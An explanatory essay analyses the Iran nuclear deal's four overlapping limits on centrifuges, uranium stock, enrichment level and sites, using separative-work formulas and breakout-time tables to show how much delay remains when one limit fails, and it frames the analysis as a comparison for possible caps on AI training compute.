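# Overlapping limits in the Iran nuclear deal, and whether AI compute caps should copy them

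## The four limits of the Iran deal and the time to a bomb's worth of uranium

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a July 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. For uranium, the deal limited the machines that enrich it, the amount of enriched uranium Iran could keep, how far Iran could enrich it, and where it could do so. The deal ended in October 2025, before any of these four limits was due to expire.

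A government that wanted to cap the development of advanced AI would face a similar choice about what to limit. It could limit the number of chips, the size of the groups in which chips work together, or the total computation used to train a system. It could also limit several of these at once, just as the Iran deal limited several quantities. Overlapping limits cap different quantities to restrain the same outcome, so that if one limit fails, another still slows a cheat.

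### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter variety that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that percentage, which is called the enrichment level. Fuel for nuclear power plants is typically enriched to 3 to 5 percent, according to Lewis in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

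Iran enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. Each centrifuge has a rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warm, so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards. The gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, and the depleted remainder is called tails. One machine achieves very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade. Iran's cascades held 164 or 174 machines each. The work a centrifuge does in a year is usually measured in separative work units, or SWU. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* points out that most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so a stock of low-enriched uranium is a large head start towards a bomb's worth of uranium.

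Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, using the plants and material it has declared. The usual benchmark is about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls this amount a significant quantity.

The measure covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into powder and then into a metal core, assembling the other components, and fitting the weapon to a missile. These would take several months or longer. A state would also be unlikely to risk everything on one untested bomb, and making several takes more uranium and more time. The measure therefore overstates how close Iran was to a usable weapon. It also leaves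 out secret plants, which American intelligence agencies thought were the more likely route. Negotiators used it anyway, partly because it converts both the number of centrifuges and the weight of uranium into months.

### Why negotiators aimed at one year

Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, traced the one-year target to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the Obama administration's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought a year's notice would give the United States more than enough time to destroy the enrichment plant. By October 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a year the minimum, and early in 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the "key red line" of the talks. That April, Barack Obama said in an interview that if Iran threw out the inspectors and went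 for a bomb, there would be over a year to respond (BTPM, 2015).

A year was supposed to be long enough to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack. Chin and Lincy thought sanctions would take longer than a year to have an effect. They cited the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it was an illusion that financial pressure would stop leaders who had already decided to break an agreement openly. If Goldston was right, the year was useful mainly because it left time for a military strike.

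Even so, two or three months was plainly too short, given how long the deal's own procedures could take. Iran could contest a request to inspect a suspect site for up to 24 days. According to *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015), a complaint about compliance then had 15 days before a commission of the parties and another 15 before their foreign ministers, and UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint reached the Security Council. Together, those steps take twelve weeks, which is about all the breakout time Iran had in 2015.

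### The four limits in the text

The White House published the main numbers in April 2015, three months before the final agreement, in a fact sheet titled *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The deal's main text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) of the E3/EU+3 and Iran, repeats them, and its technical annex, *Annex I*, gives them in more detail. Paragraph numbers below refer to the copy of the annex published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

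| Unit | Iran's position in 2015 | Limit under the deal | Duration | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Over 19,000 installed, about 10,200 of them enriching | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching, all of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years for the 5,060 at Natanz, 15 for the rest | 27, 46 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years | 56 |
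| Enrichment level | Up to 5 percent; nearly 20 percent until the interim agreement of 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years | 28 |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years | 45, 72 |

American officials put the breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. The limits' durations ran from 16 January 2016, which the parties called Implementation Day. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had eliminated 98 percent of its enriched uranium stock and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges.

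The 6,104 centrifuges were divided between two plants. Paragraph 27 allowed 5,060 at Natanz, in no more than 30 cascades. Paragraph 46 let Iran keep another 1,044 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, on condition that no uranium went into them. Some would make isotopes for medicine and industry, and the rest would stand idle. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges but only about half of those enriching uranium. Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* reports that about 10,200 were enriching in July 2015. Most of these were in the main plant at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security (2015) reported 15,420 IR-1s installed and 9,156 in use.

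The surplus machines stayed in Iran, under seal in a hall at Natanz, for use as spare parts. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, found it laughable that anyone expected Iran to leave them there during a breakout. The Brookings commentary accepted that Iran would try to use them but disputed how quickly it could. In its two fastest years, Iran installed about 5,000 and then about 6,000 centrifuges. At that rate, installing 13,000 more would take over two years, and rushing the work tends to wreck the machines. Iran would still have brought some into use within the year, so the seals only delayed their use.

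The stock limit depends on whether one weighs the uranium alone or the compound containing it. The April fact sheet set the limit at 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, while paragraph 56 set it at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". Fluorine makes up about a third of that compound's weight, so the limit allowed roughly 203 kg of uranium. The starting figure of 10,000 kg also combined different chemical forms. Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024) breaks it down into 7.6 tonnes as gas and 2.4 tonnes as oxide or in conversion to oxide, though elsewhere it puts the total across all chemical forms at nearly 12 tonnes. In February 2015 the IAEA (2015) had reported 7,952.9 kg as gas.

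Kuperman feared that the deal would cap only uranium gas, leaving Iran free to keep a large stock as oxide and convert it back within weeks. The final wording prevented this by counting both forms toward the cap. It exempted finished reactor fuel, subject to conditions, because recovering uranium from a fuel assembly is chemically difficult and inspectors would notice it.

The 3.67 percent limit on enrichment level let Iran make ordinary reactor fuel but stopped it from doing in advance the further work that takes uranium towards 90 percent. Unlike the other three limits, the limit on sites does not enter the breakout calculation. It made enriching any amount of uranium outside Natanz a breach in itself.

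Iran agreed to the four limits in Annex I, but the annex doesn't set a breakout time. American officials calculated that under these limits Iran would need a year to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The accuracy of that estimate depended on their assumptions about Iran's centrifuges.

### Cheating and mismeasurement

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, who had negotiated the technical terms, explained the design in The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015). To get a breakout time of a year, he said, "what you really need is three numbers together," meaning the number of centrifuges, the size of the stock and the enrichment level. The number of centrifuges and the size of the stock could change a little, as long as the breakout time stayed at a year. On The White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations*, another official compared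 the talks to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces had to fit together to secure that year.

This claim is weaker than it may sound, because if all three limits are needed to reach a year, the failure of any one brings the time below a year. Officials did not promise that two limits would be enough. Overlapping limits can still preserve some delay when one fails, and the amount can be calculated.

The limit on centrifuges was due to loosen first. In his April interview, Obama acknowledged that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges might cut the breakout time almost to zero, and opponents of the deal used the remark to argue against it. The Arms Control Association, writing after the final text was out, expected the breakout time to stay above two to three months even in years 14 and 15, partly because the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium would still be in force. The stockpile limit would therefore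 partly make up for the looser limit on centrifuges.

A limit can fail in two ways. The first is that Iran cheats by exceeding it, for instance by reinstalling stored centrifuges. An inspector might notice the excess. The extra centrifuges would also have only 300 kg of enriched uranium to start from, about a quarter of what a bomb requires, so they would have to enrich natural uranium for the rest.

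Iran could also follow every rule while the estimate of how much its centrifuges can enrich is wrong. The deal limited the number of centrifuges, but people disagreed about how much work each one did. The Brookings commentary assumed about one SWU a year for each IR-1 and noted that other analysts, reading the same operating history, thought the administration's predictions might be off. If the true figure had been 1.3, Iran's 5,060 machines would have done the work expected of nearly 6,600, and inspectors would have found no violation. A limit on kilograms helps here because inspectors can weigh uranium without knowing how well the centrifuges run.

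The negotiators also addressed this error directly. Paragraph 55 of the EEAS text required an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three centrifuge models before the deal took effect. By the Belfer Center's reading, a significant improvement in the IR-1 would have put Iran over the cap even if it added no centrifuges.

### Limits and verification

A limit is what a party may have or do, and verification is how the others find out whether it has complied. The two are easy to confuse because the deal usually paired them. Paragraph 28 sets the 3.67 percent enrichment limit, and paragraph 67 covers the instruments that would measure the enrichment level inside the plant. Paragraph 27 limits the number of centrifuges, while paragraph 70 provides for continuous monitoring of those in storage and paragraph 71 for daily access to the buildings at Natanz. A compliance report carried by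 Iran Watch goes through the limits in this way, recording no more than 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades, no enrichment above 3.67 percent and no nuclear material at Fordow.

Some of the deal's verification measures were not tied to a cap. Inspectors were to keep an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to do without, for 20 years, and to track uranium ore concentrate from the mill onwards for 25. These measures were meant to detect a secret programme through the parts and material it acquired, since material that went missing early in the chain would show up as a gap in the accounts. They would have outlasted the limits, so after year 15 inspectors would still have been counting rotors but would have had no agreed ceiling to compare the count against.

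An AI training run is the process in which a developer's computers use large amounts of data to adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the computation used in a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. AI chips differ in power, as centrifuges do, so analysts measure a mixed collection in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity. A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. At full speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

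## How machines, stock and enrichment level together set the breakout time

Breakout time is roughly the work still needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, divided by the work a state's centrifuges do in a year. The size and enrichment level of the state's uranium stock determine how much work is left, while the number of centrifuges and the output of each determine how fast it gets done. A fact sheet from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, gives the example of 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges starting from natural uranium. One bomb takes about 5,000 SWU and each centrifuge does 1 SWU a year, so they would need six to seven months.

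### The formula for separative work

An enrichment plant takes in feed and puts out product and tails. Call their weights F, P and T, and let f, p and t stand for the fraction of each that is uranium-235. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the total weight has to balance, and so does the weight of uranium-235:

F = P + T

F × f = P × p + T × t

Together these give the feed needed for a given amount of product:

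F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

Natural uranium has an f of 0.00711, and weapons-grade uranium has a p of 0.90. The operator chooses t by deciding how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Washington Institute's *Iranian nuclear breakout* gives 0.3 to 0.4 percent as typical. At 0.4 percent, producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 288 kg of natural uranium and leaves 287 kg of tails.

The weights alone don't show how hard the separation is. For that, engineers use a second formula:

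Work in SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value of a kilogram of uranium depends only on how fully its two isotopes are separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either isotope. The separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the total value of what went in.

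The value function scores a kilogram of natural uranium at 4.87 and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at only 1.76, because it treats the two isotopes alike and natural uranium is already more than 99 percent uranium-238. The gain in value comes almost entirely from the tails, the uranium left over after enrichment, which score 5.47 per kilogram. For each kilogram of weapons-grade product, the plant has to make 287 kg of tails, which are slightly purer in uranium-238 than natural uranium.

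Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traced the function V to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac and a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls began with entropy, a measure of disorder. Separating a mixture by a small amount lowers its entropy in proportion to 1/(x(1 − x)). They divided by x(1 − x) again because only this fraction of all pairs of molecules contains one of each isotope, and effort spent on the other pairs is wasted. The result, 1/(x(1 − x))², is the second derivative of V. Bernstein, a physicist, could not see why an argument about pairs should apply to a centrifuge, which acts on molecules one at a time. He used the function anyway, as everyone in the field does, but stressed that it gives the minimum work, which a real plant exceeds.

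### The work in one bomb

The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which comes to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent. (Many analysts count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in all, which makes the work from natural uranium a tenth smaller.) With tails at 0.4 percent, the plant needs 8,003 kg of natural uranium and leaves 7,975 kg of tails. The work is then:

27.8 × 1.758 + 7,975 × 5.473 − 8,003 × 4.869 ≈ 4,700 SWU

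The more exact figure is 4,734 SWU. It is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the choice of tails. With tails at 0.3 percent, the plant needs only 6,062 kg of natural uranium, but the work rises to 5,359 SWU. Stripping the feed more thoroughly saves uranium but takes more centrifuge time, so a state in a hurry, with natural uranium to spare, would strip it less. The Washington Institute's round figure of 5,000 SWU falls between the two results.

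Enriching uranium for a bomb takes very little work compared with fueling a civilian power reactor. Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Olli Heinonen and Simon Henderson, puts a year's fuel for one large reactor at about 120,000 SWU, as much as 24 bombs would take. The centrifuges Iran kept running under the deal would have needed about 26 years to enrich that fuel, but only about one year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

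### Why the early percentages take most of the work

Enriched uranium contains work that the centrifuges have already done. The formula shows how much remains for one bomb from different starting materials, again with tails at 0.4 percent:

| Starting enrichment level | Uranium needed | Work left | Share of the work from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 8,003 kg | 4,734 SWU | 100 percent |
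| 3.67 percent | 761 kg | 1,758 SWU | 37 percent |
| 5 percent | 541 kg | 1,424 SWU | 30 percent |
| 20 percent | 127 kg | 486 SWU | 10 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 122 SWU | 3 percent |

Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because almost all the unwanted atoms have been removed by then. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment it has 26, and at 20 percent only four. The plant also has just 127 kg of material left to process at that point, down from eight tonnes at the start.

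Published rules of thumb agree with the formula. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* says that enriching natural uranium to about 4 percent takes 60 to 70 percent of the work, and the formula gives 65 percent. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) says that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort. Before the interim agreement of 2013, Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas at that level, which the association considered nearly enough for a bomb. In an ideal plant, 188 kg would be enough, so even modest losses would have left Iran short.

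Small differences at low enrichment levels also affect the breakout time. Albright and Burkhard (2020) estimated in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that starting from 4.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent can cut it by 15 to 20 percent. The formula gives 16 percent less work, provided the state has enough 4.5 percent material to make the whole bomb.

### The baseline under the deal

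Suppose Iran had kept to every limit until the day it broke out, and had then used only the 5,060 centrifuges already enriching at Natanz. Its 300 kg of gas contained 202.8 kg of uranium. Enriching that uranium from 3.67 to 90 percent would yield 7.4 kg, about 27 percent of the 27.8 kg required. Iran would have had to make the other 20.4 kg from natural uranium.

- Enriching the existing stock to 90 percent takes 468 SWU.
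- Making the rest from natural uranium takes 3,473 SWU.
- The total is 3,941 SWU.
- At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 centrifuges do 4,554 SWU a year.
- Dividing 3,941 by 4,554 gives 0.87 of a year, or 10.4 months.

With no enriched uranium, the same machines would have needed 12.5 months. The permitted stock would therefore have saved Iran about two months, even though it contained more than a quarter of the material for a bomb. The saving is proportionally smaller because taking uranium from 3.67 percent to weapons grade still requires more than a third of the work of starting from natural uranium.

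The result also depends on the assumed output of 0.9 SWU a year for each IR-1. Heinonen and Henderson reported that Washington used a figure of 0.9 to 1.0, which others disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States tested its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s. At 1.0 SWU, the baseline falls to just over nine months. Changing the tails to 0.3 percent raises it to 11.6 months. Even under ideal conditions, then, reasonable inputs give anything from nine months to nearly twelve.

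The formula also shows how many centrifuges negotiators could trade for a given amount of stock, the flexibility Moniz had described. Each 100 kg of gas at 3.67 percent saves 264 SWU, or about three weeks of work by the permitted centrifuges. If the deal had allowed 200 kg of gas instead of 300, Iran could have run about 340 more centrifuges, roughly two cascades, with the same breakout time.

Iran's confidential long-term enrichment plan, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016, made a similar exchange between types of machine. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) reports that the plan counted each IR-1 at roughly 1 SWU a year and let Iran replace them with more advanced models from year 11. By the end of year 13, Iran could have 3,500 advanced machines if each did 3.6 SWU a year, or 2,500 if each did 5, for a total of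 about 12,500 SWU a year either way. The plan didn't reduce the number further for machines that did more than 5, so Iran could install 2,500 machines that each did 6 and reach 15,000.

With the stock held constant, breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* starts from the official figure of 12 months for 5,060 centrifuges and calculates that a four-week breakout would require 13 times as many, about 65,000. That is right for the enrichment, but a plant also needs time to rearrange its equipment, which extra centrifuges don't necessarily shorten.

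### Why officials arrived at twelve months

American officials said breakout would take at least a year, while simple division gives about ten months. The gap is actually wider because their estimate, unlike the simple division, assumed that Iran would shorten the time by starting to reinstall its stored IR-1s as soon as it broke out.

Albright and Burkhard reproduced the official figure with a calculator based on their institute's simulations of Iran's cascades, developed with engineers at the University of Virginia. On the deal's terms, with Iran reinstalling IR-1s at two cascades a month, they got 12.4 months. Adding 340 machines a month to the ideal baseline cuts the breakout time from 10.4 months to a little over eight. The difference between the two results, about four months, is the time added by the practical difficulties of running a real plant.

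During some of this time, nothing is being enriched. Iran had piped its cascades to turn natural uranium into low-enriched uranium, and they could not take it to 90 percent in one pass. Albright and Burkhard describe a four-step process, developed in Pakistan under A. Q. Khan and passed on to Iran, that takes natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, to 60 and finally to weapons grade. Engineers have to rearrange cascades for the higher steps. JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, estimated how long a breakout from a revived deal would take if Iran reinstalled advanced centrifuges. It allowed three weeks for retrieving and reinstalling equipment and two for rearranging the cascades, out of about 26 weeks. In one of their estimates for 2020, Albright and Burkhard allowed about two-thirds of a month for set-up. Such delays explain perhaps one of the four months.

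Enriching in separate steps also wastes work. In an ideal cascade, streams of different enrichment levels never mix, and partly depleted uranium from the upper stages re-enters lower down, where the incoming uranium has the same enrichment level. When a plant enriches in steps, each step leaves its own partly depleted uranium, called tails, and the work already done to enrich the tails is lost unless the plant feeds them back in.

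*Coming Up Short*, a blog post from spring 2026, gives the figures needed to calculate this loss. It models a breakout in two steps, first to 3.67 percent and then directly to 90. The second step leaves tails of 1.5 percent uranium-235, twice as rich as natural uranium. That step takes about 40 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, compared with 63 if the tails were 0.4 percent. But it also uses about 40 kg of low-enriched feed instead of 27, and each kilogram of feed takes about 4.7 SWU to make. The two steps together take about 230 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. This is a fifth more than in an ideal cascade that starts from natural uranium and leaves tails of 0.3 percent, the level the post uses for its first step.

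The post then calculates the breakout month by month, adding two cascades each month and assuming each machine produces 1 SWU a year. Iran has the 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium it needs at the end of the seventh month and finishes just under two months later, for a total of about nine months. Rearranging the cascades brings the total closer to a year, "with some hand-waving", in the post's words. The calculation also treats the permitted 300 kg as pure uranium. Starting from the 203 kg of uranium it actually contains, Iran would not reach 1,000 kg until the eighth month.

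Iran's past production offers another check. Albright's Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015), used earlier performance to estimate that about 5,000 IR-1s would produce about 100 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent each month. By the formula, that is only about 0.63 SWU a year per machine if the tails are at 0.4 percent. With that output in the baseline and two cascades added each month, breakout takes eleven months, or nearly twelve including two-thirds of a month for set-up. Officials assumed a higher output per machine, so they can't have reached their figure this way, but the result suggests that a year was a plausible estimate for the plant Iran actually ran.

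Analysts had no single correct allowance for such losses. The Arms Control Association lists several things they had to judge for themselves, including how many machines would break during the changeover and how much uranium would be wasted. Albright and Burkhard aimed for a realistic minimum breakout time, since Iran's engineers could always do worse. They thought the simple ideal calculation seriously underestimated that time for a programme like Iran's.

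Iran also had about 1,000 second-generation centrifuges, the IR-2m, in storage alongside the IR-1s. For the official figure, the US Department of Energy assumed that Iran would leave the IR-2ms there during a breakout. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would probably reinstall them early, which would cut their estimate from 12.4 months to seven or eight.

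## What protection remains when one limit fails

Under ideal conditions, the deal's limits gave a breakout time of about ten months. Recalculating that time with one limit failing completely and the others still in place shows how much the failed limit contributed.

### Removing one limit at a time

The table uses the same assumptions as the baseline: 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium, tails of 0.4 percent and 0.9 SWU a year from each IR-1. The times are for an ideal plant, so they are mainly useful for comparing one failure with another. The last column gives the closest cases that Albright (2014) simulated with a more realistic plant in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, along with two cases from Albright's August 2015 testimony.

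| What fails | Work left (SWU) | Work done per year (SWU) | Ideal breakout time | Albright's nearest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,941 | 4,554 | 10.4 months | 12 to 14 months |
| Centrifuges: twice as many enriching | 3,941 | 9,108 | 5.2 months | Over 6 months |
| Centrifuges: all 19,000 enriching | 3,941 | 17,100 | 2.8 months | Under 6 months |
| Stock: 600 kg | 3,148 | 4,554 | 8.3 months | – |
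| Stock: 10,000 kg | 1,104 to 1,758 | 4,554 | 2.9 to 4.6 months | Under 6 months |
| Enrichment level: 300 kg at 20 percent | 215 to 486 | 4,554 | 2.5 to 5.5 weeks | – |
| Both: 19,000 centrifuges and 10,000 kg | 1,104 to 1,758 | 17,100 | 3 to 5 weeks | About 2 months |

Some rows give a range because an operator with plenty of enriched uranium does not need to extract as much of the U-235 as possible. The longer times are based on tails of 0.4 percent. For the 10,000 kg stock, the shorter time is based on the 1.5 percent tails used in *Coming Up Short*. For the 20 percent stock, the shorter time is based on Iran feeding in all 300 kg, although 188 kg would be enough.

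If any one limit fails, some breakout time remains, but less than a year. Doubling the centrifuges halves the breakout time, while doubling the stock shortens it by only two months. Once the stock reaches about 1,130 kg of gas, it contains enough uranium for a whole bomb, and adding more shortens the breakout time much less. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, wrote in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Brookings, March 2014) that a cap above about 1,200 kg would hardly delay the first weapon, though it could delay later ones.

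The stock has a more abrupt effect in Albright's simulations. With 10,000 centrifuges, breakout would take six months if Iran had 1,000 kg of low-enriched gas, and about three if there were no tight limit on the stock. The ideal formula shows a much smaller drop, from 2.8 months to 2.3. The simulations differ because they follow the four steps Iran would actually use. With a full bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium, Iran could skip the first step, which ties up many machines. With less than that, it would have to run all four steps at once, leaving fewer machines for the later ones. A stock limit in a real plant therefore protects well up to about 1,000 kg and poorly beyond it. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months in late February 2020, when Iran was far over its stock limit. Their estimate is within the range in the table.

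### How long each failure would take

The table assumes that the limit has failed completely before the breakout begins. Iran would have needed a long time to reach that point, mostly because of the limit on centrifuges.

Losing the limit on enrichment level would not have shortened Iran's total time to a bomb, although it looks like the most dangerous limit to lose because 300 kg of gas at 20 percent is only weeks from a bomb. Making that much from natural uranium takes 6,784 SWU, or 18 months of work by the permitted centrifuges. Iran could have stopped at the 188 kg needed for one bomb. Making that from its permitted stock would have taken about nine months, and going from 20 to 90 percent another 1.3 months. The total is 10.4 months, the same as the baseline.

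Breaking the limit on enrichment level therefore leaves the total work unchanged but lets Iran do almost nine-tenths of it before openly heading for a bomb. The other parties would still have the full ten months to respond if they treated the first kilogram above 3.67 percent as the start of a breakout, but only five or six weeks if they argued about it for nine months. Iran also had a plausible excuse for enriching further, because its research reactor in Tehran ran on 20 percent fuel. Albright (2015) warned in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* that Iran might press to enrich more uranium for the reactor.

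In mid-2015 Iran already held about 228 kg of uranium at this level, as oxide, scrap and reactor fuel, and 127 kg would be enough for a bomb. American officials' breakout estimate excluded any of this uranium that Iran had mixed with aluminium to make fuel, apparently because they thought recovering it would take too long. Albright disagreed, citing Iraq's crash programme of 1990–91. Iraq installed recovery equipment in four months and would have needed about six more to test it and extract some 33 kg of highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. Albright calculated that if Iran recovered just 50 kg of gas at 20 percent within six months, its breakout time would fall from 12–14 months to 10–11. The final deal addressed most of this problem by requiring Iran to make the oxide into fuel plates, sell it abroad or dilute it.

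Going from the 300 kg stock limit to enough low-enriched gas for one bomb would also have been slow, taking about eight months at Albright's estimate of 100 kg a month. Adding centrifuges would have taken longer. At two cascades a month, Iran would have needed 15 months to double the number of centrifuges enriching uranium, and Moniz told the Senate that it would need two to three years to reinstall everything it had removed.

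The limit on centrifuges thus slows any attempt to exceed the two limits on uranium. The uranium limits don't slow a buildup of centrifuges, because Iran can install more machines even with a small stock of uranium.

### If the IR-1 did more work than officials thought

So far the failures have been breaches. The other kind of failure is a wrong estimate of how much work an IR-1 did.

Outside experts had argued for years about the annual output of an IR-1 centrifuge. Arms Control Wonk reported in February 2010 that their estimates had begun to overlap, after Albright and a colleague settled on 0.5 to 1.0 SWU a year. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the figure at about 0.8 for machines in a cascade, and Heinonen gave a range of 0.75 to 1. According to the Washington Institute, Iran used 0.66 in the negotiations, while the American figure was 0.9 to 1.0.

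The highest figure came from Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in August 2014 that IR-1s had a nominal output of over 3 SWU but in practice gave less than 2. Heinonen and Henderson assumed he was counting the weight of the gas, including the fluorine. Counting only the uranium, as most analysts do, lowers his figure of 2 to about 1.3.

| IR-1 output (SWU a year) | Source of the figure | Breakout with 300 kg | Breakout with 10,000 kg |
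|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran, in the talks | 14.2 months | 6.3 months |
| 0.8 | Iran Watch | 11.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.9 | United States, low | 10.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 1.0 | United States, high | 9.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.3 | Salehi's remark, converted | 7.2 months | 3.2 months |

These times again assume an ideal plant with tails of 0.4 percent. The American range changes the time by only a month, but the two Iranian figures give times seven months apart. A low figure suited Iran while it was arguing to keep more machines, but its long-term enrichment plan counted each one at roughly 1 SWU.

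An output of 1.3 SWU seems unlikely. Heinonen and Henderson themselves noted that inspectors' data showed IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. The Brookings commentary also argued that Iran had wanted a large stock of enriched uranium as an accomplished fact, so it had little reason to hold its machines back. That argument fits the years before the talks better than the talks themselves. Albright's 2014 testimony describes an Iranian offer to keep the same number of centrifuges but run them more slowly and feed them less uranium, which might have cut their output by a third. Iran could have reversed these changes within a day, and Western negotiators rejected the offer. A plant's past output is therefore only a minimum estimate of what it can produce.

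If the true output is 1.3 and officials assumed 0.9, the real breakout time is 31 percent shorter than they think, whatever the stock. But a tight stock limit still more than doubles the time left. At the true output, Iran needs seven months with 300 kg and three months with 10,000 kg. The limit can't make up for the mistake entirely, because even with no enriched uranium Iran would need only 8.6 months.

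Some analysts wanted to limit enrichment output directly. Einhorn suggested that a cap of 3,600 SWU a year could allow 4,000 IR-1s, 900 of the more powerful IR-2ms, or a mixture. Heinonen and Henderson proposed a ceiling of 5,000 SWU. Albright objected that output is hard to determine and can change, as Iran's offer had shown. He would have used SWU only to convert between types of centrifuge. The deal mostly followed Albright's approach by capping the number of IR-1s, which inspectors can count.

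### Full and partial backup

The deal's limits were partial backups for one another. If one failed, the others would still have given some protection, but they would not have kept the breakout time at a year.

With unlimited low-enriched uranium, Iran would need 1,758 SWU of enrichment to make a bomb. About 1,950 IR-1 centrifuges could do that work in a year, and Albright's simulations gave a similar number, about 2,000. If centrifuges had been capped at that level, losing the stockpile limit would not have mattered much, but the deal allowed two and a half times as many.

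No stock limit could have done the same if the centrifuge limit failed. With all 19,000 centrifuges running and no enriched uranium to start from, Iran would need 3.3 months. So the centrifuge limit could fully back up the stock limit, but not the reverse.

Partial protection may still be worth having, depending on what the remaining time is needed for. Albright's institute thought a breakout time of six months could be adequate under certain conditions. The deal's procedures for inspection, complaint and sanctions could take twelve weeks. If Iran ran twice the permitted number of centrifuges, its breakout time would be five months, enough for those procedures and some diplomacy afterwards. If it ran all 19,000, the breakout time would be 2.8 months and would run out just as the sanctions returned. After that, only military action could stop Iran, and the attack would already have to be prepared.

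A thin margin also makes honest mistakes more dangerous. In June 2014 an article in *Foreign Policy* called limits on centrifuges a fool's errand and argued for focusing on verification. The Guardian's *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) replied that if Iran had large enrichment capacity and a short breakout time, any glitch in the monitoring could be enormously significant. A glitch could come from an innocent misunderstanding over details and protocols, and the other parties would have little time to find out whether it had.

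### Trading stock for centrifuges

One criticism of the deal is that negotiators gave up overlap they could have had by letting Iran keep more centrifuges in return for a smaller stock of enriched uranium. The record of the talks shows that they discussed this exchange.

In March 2014, Einhorn used calculations by Albright's institute to show how limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium could be traded against each other. With 2,000 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,500 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, Iran would need 12 to 14 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. With 6,000 IR-1s and the same stock, it would need six months, but cutting the stock to 500 kg would bring the time back to 12 months. Negotiators who wanted a year could therefore allow three times as many centrifuges if Iran gave up two-thirds of the gas, which Einhorn saw as useful flexibility.

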